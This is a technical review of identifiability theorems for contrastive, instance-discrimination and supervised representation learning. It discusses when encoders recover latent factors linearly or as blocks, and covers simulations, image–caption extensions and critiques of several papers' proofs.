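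On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, a linear classifier on DIET's representation reached 71.4% accuracy with a ResNet-101. Balestriero quotes SimCLR scores of 52% and 54% from other papers, but those are for smaller networks. He could find no earlier method of this kind, although Wu and colleagues had tried nearly the same thing on CIFAR-10, with less success. One difference is that DIET uses heavy label smoothing, which greatly speeds up training. The target gives the correct index a probability of 0.2 and spreads the other 0.8 evenly over all indices.

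### What the theorem assumes

Reizinger and colleagues assume that each training example belongs to a hidden semantic class, such as "jaguar". The encoder never receives the class. The other premises are:

- Each class $c$ has a vector $v_c$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. No hyperplane contains all the class vectors, so there are at least $d + 1$ of them.
- The factors behind an altered copy of any example in class $c$ follow a vMF distribution around the class vector, $p(z \mid c) \propto e^{\kappa v_c^\top z}$, with the same $\kappa$ for every class.
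- All indices are equally frequent in training.
- The mixing function $g$ is continuous and injective.
- The encoder is continuous, has $d$ outputs and is flexible enough, and training reaches the global minimum.

Under these premises, $h$ is an invertible linear map, and all examples of a class have the same weight vector.

The second premise seems odd at first because it gives every jaguar photograph the same distribution of altered copies, as if cropping and recolouring one photograph could produce any other.

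### Why weight vectors coincide and the encoder is linear

A cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities are correct. Since all indices are equally frequent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{e^{\beta w_i^\top h(z)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta w_j^\top h(z)}} = \frac{p(z \mid i)}{\sum_j p(z \mid j)}.$$

Divide this equation for example $i$ by the same equation for example $k$ and take logarithms. Both sums cancel. So do the normalising constants of the two vMF distributions, because they share the same $\kappa$. What remains is

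$$\beta\,(w_i - w_k)^\top h(z) = \kappa\,(v_{c(i)} - v_{c(k)})^\top z,$$

where $c(i)$ is the class of example $i$.

The next step is to show that the values of $h(z)$ span all $d$ dimensions. The differences between class vectors span them, so the right side yields $d$ linearly independent functions of $z$ as the pair of examples varies. The left side has to produce the same functions as weighted sums of the encoder's outputs. If the outputs stayed within $d - 1$ dimensions, they could produce at most $d - 1$ independent functions. (Reizinger and colleagues reach this point through the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a result about continuous maps of spheres.)

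Let $i$ and $k$ be two jaguars. Their class vectors are equal, so the right side is zero for every $z$, and $w_i - w_k is perpendicular to every value of $h$. Since these values span the whole space, $w_i = w_k$. This makes sense, because nothing in the altered picture indicates which jaguar it came from. With ten examples per class, the best classifier can only give each of the ten a tenth of the class's probability, so the loss can't fall below $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.

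Linearity follows as in Roeder and colleagues' comparison of two networks, with the true factors in place of the second network. Choose $d + 1$ classes whose vectors lie in no common hyperplane. Put the differences between the first class vector and the others into the columns of a matrix $V$, and the corresponding differences between weight vectors into $U$. Then

$$\beta\, U^\top h(z) = \kappa\, V^\top z, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h(z) = \frac{\kappa}{\beta}\,(U^\top)^{-1} V^\top z.$$

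The choice of classes makes $V$ invertible. $U$ must also be invertible, because otherwise the left side could not take every value that the right side takes.

This proof compares two indices for the same picture, so the frequency of each scene cancels. The marginal therefore doesn't have to be uniform, although it does for ordinary InfoNCE. When Reizinger and colleagues concentrated the class vectors in part of the sphere, R² stayed between 98.2% and 99.2%.

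The proof also works if every class contains a single example. The vector $v_i$ is then the centre of the altered copies of example $i$, and the weight vectors no longer coincide, but the encoder is still linear. Linearity therefore holds even though cropping a photograph of one jaguar never produces a photograph of another. The altered copies must instead scatter around every photograph in the same way, which is more plausible because the same random alterations apply to every photograph.

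### Fixing the lengths of the vectors

Reizinger and colleagues prove four versions of the theorem, which differ in whether the outputs and weight vectors must have length 1. Here $R$ is an orthogonal matrix and $\psi$ is a constant vector.

| Encoder outputs | Weight vectors | Recovery map | Weight vector of class $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1 | Length 1 | $Rz$ | $R v_c$, with $\beta = \kappa$ |
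| Length 1 | Free | $Rz$ | $(\kappa/\beta) R v_c + \psi$ |
| Free | Length 1 | $(\kappa/\beta) Rz$ | $R v_c$ |
| Free | Free | Any invertible linear map | Affine function of $v_c$ |

The original DIET corresponds to the last row. The first two rows follow because a linear map that maps every unit vector to a unit vector is orthogonal.

The third row needs more varied class vectors, and the paper's condition is too weak. It requires the matrix whose rows contain the entries of $v_c$ and their squares to have rank $2d$, which $2d$ random class vectors satisfy. But take four classes in two dimensions, at $(\pm 0.8, \pm 0.6)$. Multiplying the first coordinate by 3/4 and the second by 4/3 moves them to $(\pm 0.6, \pm 0.8)$, which still have length 1, so these are permissible weight vectors. An encoder with

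$$h(z) = \frac{\kappa}{\beta}\left(\tfrac{4}{3} z_1,\; \tfrac{3}{4} z_2\right)$$

then gives exactly the right log-odds, although it stretches the factors. The condition excludes this rectangle of class vectors but admits the same rectangle turned by 30 degrees, where the same stretch works along the turned axes.

Orthogonal recovery requires the unit sphere to be the only ellipsoid through all the class vectors. If the vectors are in general position, this takes $d(d+3)/2$ of them, which is 20 for $d = 5$ factors and 230 for $d = 20$. Linear recovery still needs only $d + 1$ classes.

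### From indices to category labels

An example's index is an arbitrary label, so the argument also covers a classifier trained on ordinary class labels. The loss then has one weight vector per class, and the proof is the same from the log-odds onwards. This is Reizinger and colleagues' second theorem, which they offer as an explanation for why factors are so often linearly decodable from ordinary classifiers.

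The supervised theorem assumes that all classes are equally frequent, which Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge is often false. Zhou and Klindt observe that unequal frequencies only add a constant to each class's score, which the bias terms of an ordinary classifier can absorb. Bias terms also account for classes with different $\kappa$ on the sphere, since the log-odds are still linear in $z$ apart from a constant.

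The number of outputs is more of a problem. Zhou and Klindt assume that the probability of label $y$ is proportional to $e^{w_y^{*\top} z}$, where $w_y^*$ is a vector for each label. Let $n'$ be the number of dimensions that the differences between these vectors span, so that the labels depend on $n'$ linear combinations of the factors. If the encoder has at least $n'$ outputs, every optimal encoder has the form

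$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z).$$

The matrix $A$ has rank $n'$, and $\nu(z)$ is a part of the representation that does not affect the classifier's output, so it may be any function of the factors, however nonlinear. With fewer than $n'$ outputs, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In simulations with $n' = 8$, nonlinear encoders with two, four or six outputs matched the true probabilities better than linear ones. With eight or ten outputs, both kinds matched them almost perfectly.

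### What correct predictions leave undetermined

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) generalizes the point about ignored outputs. A trained classifier consists of an encoder and a head, which turns the encoder's representation into predictions. Many encoder-head pairs make identical predictions, and the set of all such pairs is called a fiber. Predictions determine a property of the representation only if every permissible pair in the fiber has that property.

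Appending any quantity $q(x)$ to the representation and letting the head ignore it can change most properties of interest without changing the predictions. For example, a representation that contained no information about the background may now contain all of it.

Linearity fails the criterion in general for the same reason. If the encoder computes $Az$, appending $z_1^3$ to its output leaves the loss at its minimum. A nonlinear head would make this worse, since it could undo any invertible warping of the representation. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem avoids both problems because its head is linear and its encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are factors. Networks in practice have hundreds or thousands of outputs. The factors that the labels depend on are still linearly decodable, but the representation as a whole needn't be linear in them.

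Sevetlidis also compared trained networks on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds against a background of land or water. With ordinary training, test accuracy was 87.7%, and a probe predicted the background from the representation with 88.7% accuracy. With a narrow bottleneck, test accuracy was 88.3% and the probe's accuracy was 82.1%. The bottleneck network's representation varied in about two effective dimensions, compared with 36 for ordinary training. Networks with similar task accuracy can evidently differ in what else their representations contain.

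### Simulations with known factors

Reizinger and colleagues tested both theorems on simulated factors. They drew 1,000 examples around class vectors spread evenly over the sphere, passed the factors through an invertible random network, and trained an encoder. The table gives the R² of the factors on held-out data, averaged over five runs. There are five factors, 100 classes, and $\kappa = 10$ unless the first column lists a different value.

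| Setting | Index labels, weights of length 1 (%) | Index labels, free weights (%) | Class labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| 10 factors | 92.5 | 93.0 | 97.2 |
| 20 factors | 70.8 | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| 10 classes | 88.6 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| 1,000 classes | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| κ = 50 | 45.0 | 72.5 | 65.5 |
| Normal distribution | 98.7 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| Laplace distribution | 85.2 | 85.4 | 85.4 |

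With five factors and moderate clustering, recovery is close to perfect. The row with 1,000 classes has as many classes as examples, so it comes closest to giving each example its own class. Recovery is much worse with 20 factors, even though 100 classes are more than enough for the linear theorem. Class vectors are easier to recover than the factors of single examples. Their R² was still 97.1% with 20 factors and weights of length 1.

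The theorem holds for any $\kappa$, so the low scores at $\kappa = 50$ must come from training. For two classes at right angles, the correct log-odds at the centre of one of them are 50, which gives the other a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. An encoder that makes the log-odds 25 has almost the same loss but the wrong geometry. Reizinger and colleagues likewise attribute the drop to the loss nearly reaching its minimum before the encoder has learned the finer structure. The remaining gradient is then small compared with the noise from random batches, and larger batches improved recovery.

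They count the last two rows as violations of the theorem, but the normal distribution hardly violates it. If all classes have the same variance, the log-odds are linear in $z$, as in time-contrastive learning with changing means. The proof therefore predicts the high score, so the score isn't evidence that the result is robust.

The Laplace distribution does violate the theory's assumptions. Each factor contributes $|z_m - v_{k,m}| - |z_m - v_{i,m}|$ to the log-odds (up to a scale), where $v_{i,m}$ is coordinate $m$ of the class vector for example $i$. This difference is constant once $z_m$ is above both $v_{k,m}$ and $v_{i,m}$, or below both, so representing how far out $z_m$ is doesn't improve the encoder's predictions. Class vectors have coordinates between −1 and 1, so the loss of information should begin outside that range. Reizinger and colleagues found that R² did fall as they widened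 a truncated Laplace distribution from ±1 to ±3, which they attributed to the distribution's heavy tails.

In another experiment, they replaced a share of the labels with random ones, and recovery barely declined until the share exceeded 80%. Averaged over the random replacements, the loss is the same as with label smoothing of strength equal to that share, so the experiment covers the value of 0.8 that Balestriero recommends.

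Symmetric noise does change the optimal scores, contrary to their explanation. With only two examples and 80% smoothing, log-odds of 2.20 shrink to 0.32 and log-odds of 4.60 shrink to 0.40, which is far from linear. The effect is smaller in a large dataset. With 1,000 examples, smoothing gives each index only 0.0008 of probability, which distorts the odds mainly for indices that were already unlikely.

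### Pictures with known categories

For images, Reizinger and colleagues used five standard disentanglement datasets, including MPI3D and dSprites, which contains simple white shapes. They trained a ResNet-18 with 512 outputs to predict each image's category, then used linear regression to predict other factors from the representation. They left out periodic factors such as orientation, which can't be mapped onto a line without a break. The scores are correlations between true and predicted values.

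| Dataset and factor | From raw pixels | From the network |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| dSprites, scale | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Shapes3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Cars3D, camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| smallNORB, camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| MPI3D photographs, horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| MPI3D photographs, vertical position | 0.44 | 0.71 |

A correlation of 0.71 corresponds to an R² of about 0.50, so recovery ranges from nearly complete to half of the variance.

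The theorem probably doesn't explain these numbers. Each of the three shapes in dSprites appears at every position and scale, so shape is independent of position, and the best possible classifier doesn't need to represent position. Three classes also provide at most two independent differences between class vectors, too few for the dataset's factors. In Zhou and Klindt's formula, position belongs to $\nu(z)$, which the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover. The network kept position linearly readable for some other reason, perhaps because convolutional layers preserve the spatial layout of an image. The comparison includes only raw pixels as a baseline. An untrained network of the same size would have been useful too, given how much Kutluozen and colleagues could decode from random networks.

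The experiment on photographs uses ImageNet-X, in which human annotators marked whether each picture is unusual for its category in pose, colour, background, brightness and other respects. Reizinger and colleagues took a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ordinary ImageNet labels, and fitted linear classifiers to predict these factors from the second-to-last layer. For most factors, accuracy was significantly above the chance level of 50%. Linear classifiers could also predict some factors, such as whether a picture is darker or brighter than usual, from untrained networks or from the pixels.

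These annotations are yes-or-no judgements and, as Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge, probably not the factors that generated the photographs. A linear classifier only has to put most pictures on the correct side of a boundary, which it can do even if the representation warps the underlying quantity. Above-chance accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence of linear recovery than a high R² for a continuous factor.

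Both experiments used category labels, so the only evidence that index labels lead to linear recovery comes from simulated vectors mixed by a small network. Training DIET on 3DIdent would test this directly. It would also test the theory more fairly than predicting categories does, because thousands of indices provide many more independent differences than three shapes do.

### Would real classes have this shape?

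For category labels, the hardest premise to accept is that all classes scatter in the same way. Jaguars vary little in hue and cars vary a great deal. Suppose the hue $z_1$ is normal with mean zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for jaguars and 2 for cars. The log-odds of "jaguar" against "car" then contain the term

$$-\frac{z_1^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.25} - \frac{1}{4}\right) = -1.875\, z_1^2.$$

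The classifier has to use the square of the hue, so the best encoder outputs that square, as in time-contrastive learning with changing variances. A class with two clusters, such as jaguars photographed by day and by night, causes a similar problem, because the logarithm of a sum of two bell curves isn't linear in $z$.

Index labels depend on how the alterations act on the factors, though not on the shape of a category. A random crop may remove a small object from a photograph, but it changes little in a close-up. Reizinger and colleagues also point out that an object's pose doesn't fit on a sphere of this kind, because three-dimensional rotations form a space with a different shape.

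### Causal relations among the factors

In this model, the class influences the factors, but no factor influences another. The vMF assumption therefore rules out the stagehand's rule. Assuming that the factors are independent given an auxiliary variable usually rules it out too.

The premise is stricter than necessary when the factors determine the label, as when an annotator names what a photograph shows. In that case, Zhou and Klindt's theorem allows any distribution of the factors, even if they cause each other, provided that the label probabilities have the assumed form. However, the labels may depend on only a few combinations of the $n$ factors. In a simulation where they depended on $n'$ combinations, linear regression recovered about $n'/n$ of the variance of all the factors.

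A causal relation can change what the encoder recovers when the class comes first. Let the class be the play on stage. Each play $c$ shifts the object's hue by $\mu_1(c)$ and the lamp's hue by $\mu_2(c)$, and the stagehand follows a rule $m$:

$$z_1 := \mu_1(c) + u_1, \qquad z_2 := m(z_1) + \mu_2(c) + u_2,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent normal noise with variance 1. Expanding the squares in the log-density gives

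$$\log p(z \mid c) = \mu_1(c)\, z_1 + \mu_2(c)\,\left[z_2 - m(z_1)\right] + a(z) + b(c).$$

The term $a(z)$ is the same for every play and cancels in the log-odds, and the classifier's biases can absorb $b(c)$. If the shifts vary enough between plays, the theorem's argument shows that an encoder with two outputs is affine in $z_1$ and $z_2 - m(z_1)$. This is still an affine function of the two hues when $m$ is a straight line, but when $m$ is curved, the encoder recovers how far the lamp departs from the stagehand's rule, and a linear regression can't fully recover the lamp's hue from its outputs.

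## Factors that both members of a pair share

Most of the theorems so far assume a formula for how the factors vary, either within a pair or between classes, and several rule out causal relations such as the stagehand's rule. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues assumes no such formula and allows any dependence among the factors. However, it covers only the factors that both members of a pair share, and it recovers them as a block rather than individually.

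### Content, style and the augmented scene

The theorem splits the factors into two groups, $z = (c, s)$. The content $c$ is identical in both members of every pair, while the style $s$ may change. If the two images in each 3DIdent pair differed only in the lamp's hue, that hue would be style and the other nine factors would be content.

The augmentations alone decide which factors are which. Colour distortion, for example, makes hue part of the style.

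The premises are:

- The partner's content equals the anchor's, $\tilde c = c$, with probability one.
- In each pair, a random set of style factors changes and the rest stay the same. Every style factor has some chance of being in the set, and the new values can fall anywhere within some distance of the old ones.
- The factors are continuous, and their joint density is smooth and positive almost everywhere on an open region without holes.
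- The mixing function $g$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse.

The second premise allows for augmentations that affect only some factors, such as flipping a picture, which doesn't change its colours. If both members of a pair are augmented copies, they differ in every style factor that either augmentation changed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think this is why pairing two augmented copies usually works better than pairing one with the original.

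The augmentation also has a causal interpretation. Let the object's hue be content, $z_1 := u_1$, and let the stagehand's rule for the lamp's hue be $z_2 := z_1 + u_2$. With $u_1 = 0.4$ and $u_2 = 0.1$, the lamp's hue is 0.5. A soft intervention changes a variable's equation without necessarily cutting the variable off from its causes. Here it might add a random nudge of 0.2 to the lamp's hue, which raises it to 0.7. The noise terms keep their old values, so the object's hue stays at 0.4. The partner therefore shows the counterfactual scene that would have occurred if the stagehand had slipped and everything else had been the same.

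On this reading, content may cause style, but not the reverse. If the lamp's hue influenced the object's, changing the lamp's hue would also change the object's, which would then no longer be content. The proof requires only the joint density of the factors and the fact that content stays fixed, so it doesn't depend on the direction of causation.

### The theorem

Let $n_c$ be the number of content factors. The encoder has exactly $n_c$ outputs, each between 0 and 1, and minimises

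$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x) \rVert^2\right] - H(f(x)).$$

The first term measures alignment. $H$ is the differential entropy, which measures how evenly the representations fill the unit cube. Its highest possible value is 0, and only the uniform distribution attains it. According to the theorem, every smooth encoder that minimises this loss has the recovery map

$$h(c, s) = \phi(c)$$

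for some invertible $\phi$. The representation contains all of the content and none of the style.

The loss resembles the limit of InfoNCE for many negatives, which also has an alignment term and a term that spreads the representations out, so von Kügelgen and colleagues offer the theorem as a justification for InfoNCE. But Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, warn that the two losses need not have the same minimisers.

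An encoder with a single output between 0 and 1 shows the difference. With squared distances and $\tau = 1$, the spreading term of InfoNCE is about −0.15 if the outputs are uniform, and about −0.38 if the encoder sends half of the pictures very close to 0 and the other half very close to 1. Both encoders can have perfect alignment, so InfoNCE is lower for the second, even though its representation loses almost all of the content. At low temperatures the spreading term approximates the negative entropy (up to a constant), and the two losses agree much better.

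### How alignment removes style and entropy keeps content

The proof first shows that the loss can reach zero. It uses Darmois's construction again, replacing each content factor with its rank among scenes that share the preceding factors. The resulting numbers are uniform on the cube, and they are the same for both members of a pair because they depend only on content. An encoder that computes them has a loss of zero, with both terms at their minimum. Every other minimiser must therefore also have perfect alignment and uniform outputs.

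A perfectly aligned representation cannot depend on style. Suppose it increased with the lamp's hue around 0.5. Then two scenes that were identical except for a hue slightly above 0.5 in one and slightly below in the other would have different representations. By the second premise, such pairs (or pairs in which other style factors also change by a tiny amount) occur with positive probability. The alignment error would then be positive, which contradicts the first step.

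The remaining map $\phi$ takes $n_c$ content factors to $n_c$ uniform outputs. Because the outputs are uniform, $\phi$ cannot flatten any region, which would concentrate probability in one place. With one content factor, $\phi$ must therefore be either increasing or decreasing everywhere, so it is invertible.

With more factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues rely on Zimmermann and colleagues' proposition that such a map is always a bijection. This step doesn't seem justified for an open region. For example, the spiral ramp of a car park never folds back on itself, yet several levels cover the same spot when seen from above, and the cars can still be spread evenly over the ground. For a similar loss, Cai and colleagues prove only that the map is invertible near almost every point, and they say explicitly that distinct, separated scenes may share a representation.

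Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that an invertible encoder needs no entropy term, because it can't discard information, and that aligning $n_c$ of its outputs is enough to isolate the content. Standard image encoders, however, are not invertible.

### Why the result is a block

This loss does not determine the shape of $\phi$. Both members of a pair have the same content, so every function of content has perfect alignment, and the pairs contain no information about which contents are close to each other. The only remaining constraint is that the outputs be uniform, and many maps satisfy it.

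For example, suppose the object's position and the ground's hue are both content in the two renderers from the beginning. An encoder that outputs these two factors has zero loss, and so does one that outputs the alternative factors, which are nonlinear mixtures of them.

Even a single content factor is distorted nonlinearly unless its distribution is uniform. If the factor is a standard Gaussian, the encoder has to output its cumulative probability (or one minus that). Factor values of 0, 1 and 2 become 0.50, 0.84 and 0.98, so the step from 1 to 2 is less than half as large in the representation as the step from 0 to 1. A linear regression would still have an R² of $3/\pi \approx 0.95$, so an R² in the mid-nineties is only weak evidence that the factor was recovered linearly.

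### Simulations with dependent factors

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem with five content and five style factors, all Gaussian, which they mixed with a random three-layer network. They trained the encoder with InfoNCE on squared distances. In the last row of the table, each style factor is centred on a linear function of the content.

| Chance that a style factor changes | Dependence among factors | Content R², nonlinear | Content R², linear | Style R², nonlinear |
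|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | None | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 75% | Within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 75% | The same, and content causes style | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The style score of 0.80 is mostly compatible with the theorem, because style that content causes is partly predictable from content alone.

The 0.37 in the row above has a different cause. Content and style are independent there, so a representation of content alone could not predict style, and the encoder must have kept some style information. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that correlated content effectively has fewer dimensions, so three outputs were nearly enough to represent all five content factors, and the encoder used the spare capacity for style. Strictly, the theorem still applies to correlated content, so training failed to reach the optimum it describes.

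The number of outputs has the same effect when the factors are uncorrelated. The encoder learned a mixture of some of the content when it had fewer outputs than content factors, and it added style when it had more, because that raises the entropy. With real data, users don't know the number of content factors, $n_c$, when they choose the number of outputs.

The linear scores are higher than the theorem guarantees because these encoders happened to represent content almost linearly, although another minimiser of the same loss would not.

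### Pictures and captions

An augmented photograph and its original come from the same mixing function. A photograph and its caption don't. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extended the theorem to two mixing functions, each with some factors of its own:

$$x_1 = g_1(c, s, m_1), \qquad x_2 = g_2(c, \tilde s, m_2).$$

For a picture, $m_1$ might include the angle of the lamp, which no caption mentions. For a caption, $m_2$ might be the style of phrasing. Each kind of data has its own encoder, and the loss becomes

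$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f_1(x_1) - f_2(x_2) \rVert\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(f_1(x_1)) + H(f_2(x_2))\right].$$

Under otherwise similar premises, both encoders recover the content up to an invertible map. Their representations exclude the private factors for the same reason they exclude style. If the picture's representation depended on the lamp's angle, the caption's encoder could not match it. Perfect alignment also makes the two invertible maps equal, so a picture and a caption with the same content have the same representation.

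In simulations like those above, R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 for content and 0.00 for the private factors. It reached 0.89 for style when content caused style.

Daunhawer and colleagues also rendered pictures of coloured objects and generated captions for them automatically. Captions and pictures shared the object's shape and position. The object's hue was style, because the caption named the nearest colour from one of three palettes, chosen at random. The encoders represented shape and position well once they had three or four outputs, and with more outputs they also represented colour. They mostly discarded the picture's private factors, however many outputs they had. But a classifier could identify from the encoders' outputs which of five kinds of phrasing a caption used, with 48% to 80% accuracy, even though phrasing has no counterpart in the picture.

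Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, while the theorem requires continuous factors. Captions pose a more basic problem because no smooth invertible map exists from continuous factors to strings of words. For example, the exact value of a continuously varying hue can't be recovered from the word "red".

### Captions that omit or alter factors

Cai and colleagues model captions that omit some of the factors people could describe and get others wrong at random. For example, the caption "a red cat" for a large black cat omits size and gets colour wrong. They prove that the encoders' outputs depend only on the factors that captions include and never get wrong, whatever the causal relations among all the factors. As before, the number of outputs must match the number of these factors, and the theorem applies to the loss with the entropy term.

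The causal relations matter less here than under an intervention, because a captioner who mistakenly writes "red" doesn't change the cat's colour or anything that colour causes. Cai and colleagues can therefore drop the rule that only content may cause style.

In simulations with ten independent factors, R² was near 1 for the factors that captions kept and near 0 for those they omitted. When the factors were correlated, some of the omitted ones became partly predictable from the rest. When Cai and colleagues shifted the distribution of two factors after training, classifiers did better if the training captions had left out or altered suitable factors.

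Real training probably drops fewer factors than the theorem predicts. Under the theorem, a factor counts as altered even if only one caption in a thousand is wrong about it, and the optimal encoder then drops it completely. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude from their experiments that an encoder with enough capacity can represent any shared factor, even an imperfectly shared one.

Cai and colleagues also counted words in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. The average colour term appears in 2.16% of captions, and the average term for post-processing, such as a photo filter, appears in about 0.01%. Two models trained on this collection recognised often-mentioned groups, such as animals and objects, better than rarely mentioned ones, such as emotions. This fits the theorem, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that emotions may be harder to see.

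### Several partial views

With more than two sources, comparing different sets of them can split the content into smaller blocks. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, give the example of a patient with an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test, each of which reveals some but not all aspects of the patient's health.

The theorem covers any number of observations $x_k = g_k(z_{S_k})$, where $S_k$ lists the factors that observation $k$ depends on. The factors may cause each other. For any set of observations, the encoders recover the factors that the whole set shares, again up to an invertible map, if they minimise the sum of the alignment errors between all pairs minus the entropies of their outputs.

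Their running example has six factors and four observations, each of which lacks one factor. The first lacks $z_6$, the second $z_4$, the third $z_5$ and the fourth $z_3$.

| Observations compared | Factors they all share |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $z_1, z_2, z_3, z_5$ |
| 1 and 3 | $z_1, z_2, z_3, z_4$ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $z_1, z_2, z_3$ |
| All four | $z_1, z_2$ |

The third row is the intersection of the first two. Yao and colleagues prove that the intersection of two recovered blocks can always be recovered, because the blocks can serve as a new pair of observations. Every observation in this example contains both $z_1$ and $z_2$, so no comparison separates them. A fifth observation with $z_1$ but without $z_2$ would isolate $z_1$, though possibly in warped form.

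Subtracting one block from another is harder. Isolating $z_3$ requires removing $z_1$ and $z_2$ from the block in the third row, and Yao and colleagues can guarantee this only if $z_3$ is independent of the other two. Without independence, subtraction can fail, as it does under the stagehand's rule. If we know the object's hue and look for a variable that is independent of it and, together with it, determines both hues, we find the stagehand's noise $u_2$ rather than the lamp's hue. Merging two overlapping blocks into one also requires independence.

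Training separate encoders for every comparison takes a lot of compute. Four observations allow eleven comparisons, which would require 28 encoders. Under a second theorem, one encoder per observation is enough. For each comparison, a list of zeros and ones selects which of each encoder's outputs must agree with those of the other encoders, and training favours lists that select as many outputs as possible. The user must know how many factors each observation depends on, but not how many any two observations share.

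The entropy term pushes the encoder's outputs toward a uniform distribution on a cube, which would make them independent of each other. Independent outputs could not match individual factors that are dependent. Yao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term to a further transformation of the outputs, which keeps the encoder from losing information without forcing its outputs to be independent.

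Simulations with independent factors agreed with the theory, with an R² near 1 for shared factors and near 0 for the others. Finding the best lists is difficult in practice, and Yao and colleagues supplied the correct ones for their main experiment with pictures and captions. Their method only partly separated individual factors in images. On a measure that equals 1 when every coordinate encodes a single factor, it scored 0.42 on MPI3D and 0.30 on 3DIdent, compared with 0.11 and 0.09 for an autoencoder-based method.

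### Coupled factors and linear recovery

Linear recovery becomes possible again if the two sources share their factors only approximately. In *Beyond DAGs*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give pictures and captions separate factors, $z_x$ and $z_t$, that are statistically coupled. They call this a latent partial causal model because it leaves open which of the two causes the other. Some captions describe existing photographs, and some images come from written prompts. A single directed acyclic graph, in which every arrow points from cause to effect, can't represent both cases, so the model links $z_x$ and $z_t$ with an undirected edge.

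The linear result depends on assumptions that don't follow from the edge itself. The picture's factors must be uniform on a sphere, and the caption's must follow a von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distribution around them. Zimmermann and colleagues make the same assumptions about a pair, and here the caption is the second member. Liu and colleagues show that the two encoders have the same recovery map at the optimum, so the earlier proof applies.

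The density ratio leads to linearity more directly. With $h_x$ and $h_t$ for the two recovery maps, the optimal scores satisfy

$$\frac{h_x^\top h_t}{\tau} = \kappa\, z_x^\top z_t + \text{constant}.$$

The right side contains neither the picture's private factors nor the caption's. Subtracting one caption's equation from another's leaves a linear equation in $z_x$, as in Roeder and colleagues' argument, and enough such equations determine $h_x$. Since the representations have a fixed length, the linear map must be orthogonal. Liu and colleagues also prove a version for convex bodies, where a suitable distance identifies each factor up to order and scale.

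This requires the caption's factors to scatter equally around the picture's in every direction, so a caption can't convey the object's shape exactly but its hue only roughly. Liu and colleagues name these assumptions as a main limitation.

In the two-source simulations, R² was 99.5% when the assumptions held and between 88.5% and 99.4% when they didn't. The lowest scores were for unbounded factors with a normal conditional distribution, at 88.5% with a Laplace marginal and 89.2% with a normal marginal. Zimmermann and colleagues had obtained more than 98% in both cases with a single mixing function, so training on two sources may be less robust to violations of the assumptions.

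Liu and colleagues then turned to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained contrastively on images and captions from the web. The true factors behind this data are unknown, so they looked for indirect evidence. They applied linear ICA to CLIP's representations of celebrity photographs and trained a decoder to turn the results back into pictures. Varying one coordinate at a time changed recognisable attributes of the face, of which they report 16.

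Linear classifiers were also fitted to two labelled images per ImageNet category. The last column of the table gives the average over four altered versions of ImageNet, including one made up of sketches. The second method in each pair reduces the dimension with principal component analysis (PCA) before ICA.

| CLIP encoder | Input to the classifier | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Altered versions (%) |
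|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP's representation | 31.95 | 15.77 |
| ResNet-50 | After PCA and ICA | 34.12 | 18.99 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP's representation | 44.97 | 32.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | After PCA and ICA | 46.57 | 37.13 |

The gains are consistent, but they provide little evidence about the spherical theorem. Rotation leaves a uniform distribution on a sphere unchanged, and the same is true of the vMF conditional. If CLIP's data satisfied the theorem's premises, ICA could not identify the factors' axes. Any axes it did find must come from structure that those premises exclude. Accuracy may also have improved simply because ICA starts by whitening the representation, and rescaling the coordinates can help a regularised classifier that has only two examples per category.

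## What happens to linear recovery when factors vary unequally

The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues assumes that all factors vary equally within a pair, and the theorem about content and style assumes that some factors never vary. Most augmentations probably fall between these cases. A random crop, for example, changes an object's position a lot and its hue hardly at all. Ordinary InfoNCE handles such differences poorly, and the encoder that minimizes its loss may be far from linear in the factors.

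### Which scenes can be partners

Zaliaduonis and colleagues start from the question of which scenes can occur as partners at all. Let $z'$ be a scene drawn from the dataset independently of the anchor $z$. Their diversity condition requires that, for almost every anchor and every set of scenes $A$,

$$P(\tilde z \in A \mid z) = 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad P(z' \in A) = 0.$$

The pair conditional must give positive probability to every region of latent space where data occur. The vMF distribution meets this condition because its density is positive on the whole sphere. An augmentation that never changes the object's hue violates it, because it never pairs a scene with scenes of other hues, which make up nearly the whole dataset.

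The proof of linear recovery uses the diversity condition in one step. Matching the two pair conditionals shows only that the encoder preserves distances for almost all positive pairs. The diversity condition extends this to almost all pairs of independently drawn scenes, because any set of partners with probability zero under the pair conditional also has probability zero under the marginal.

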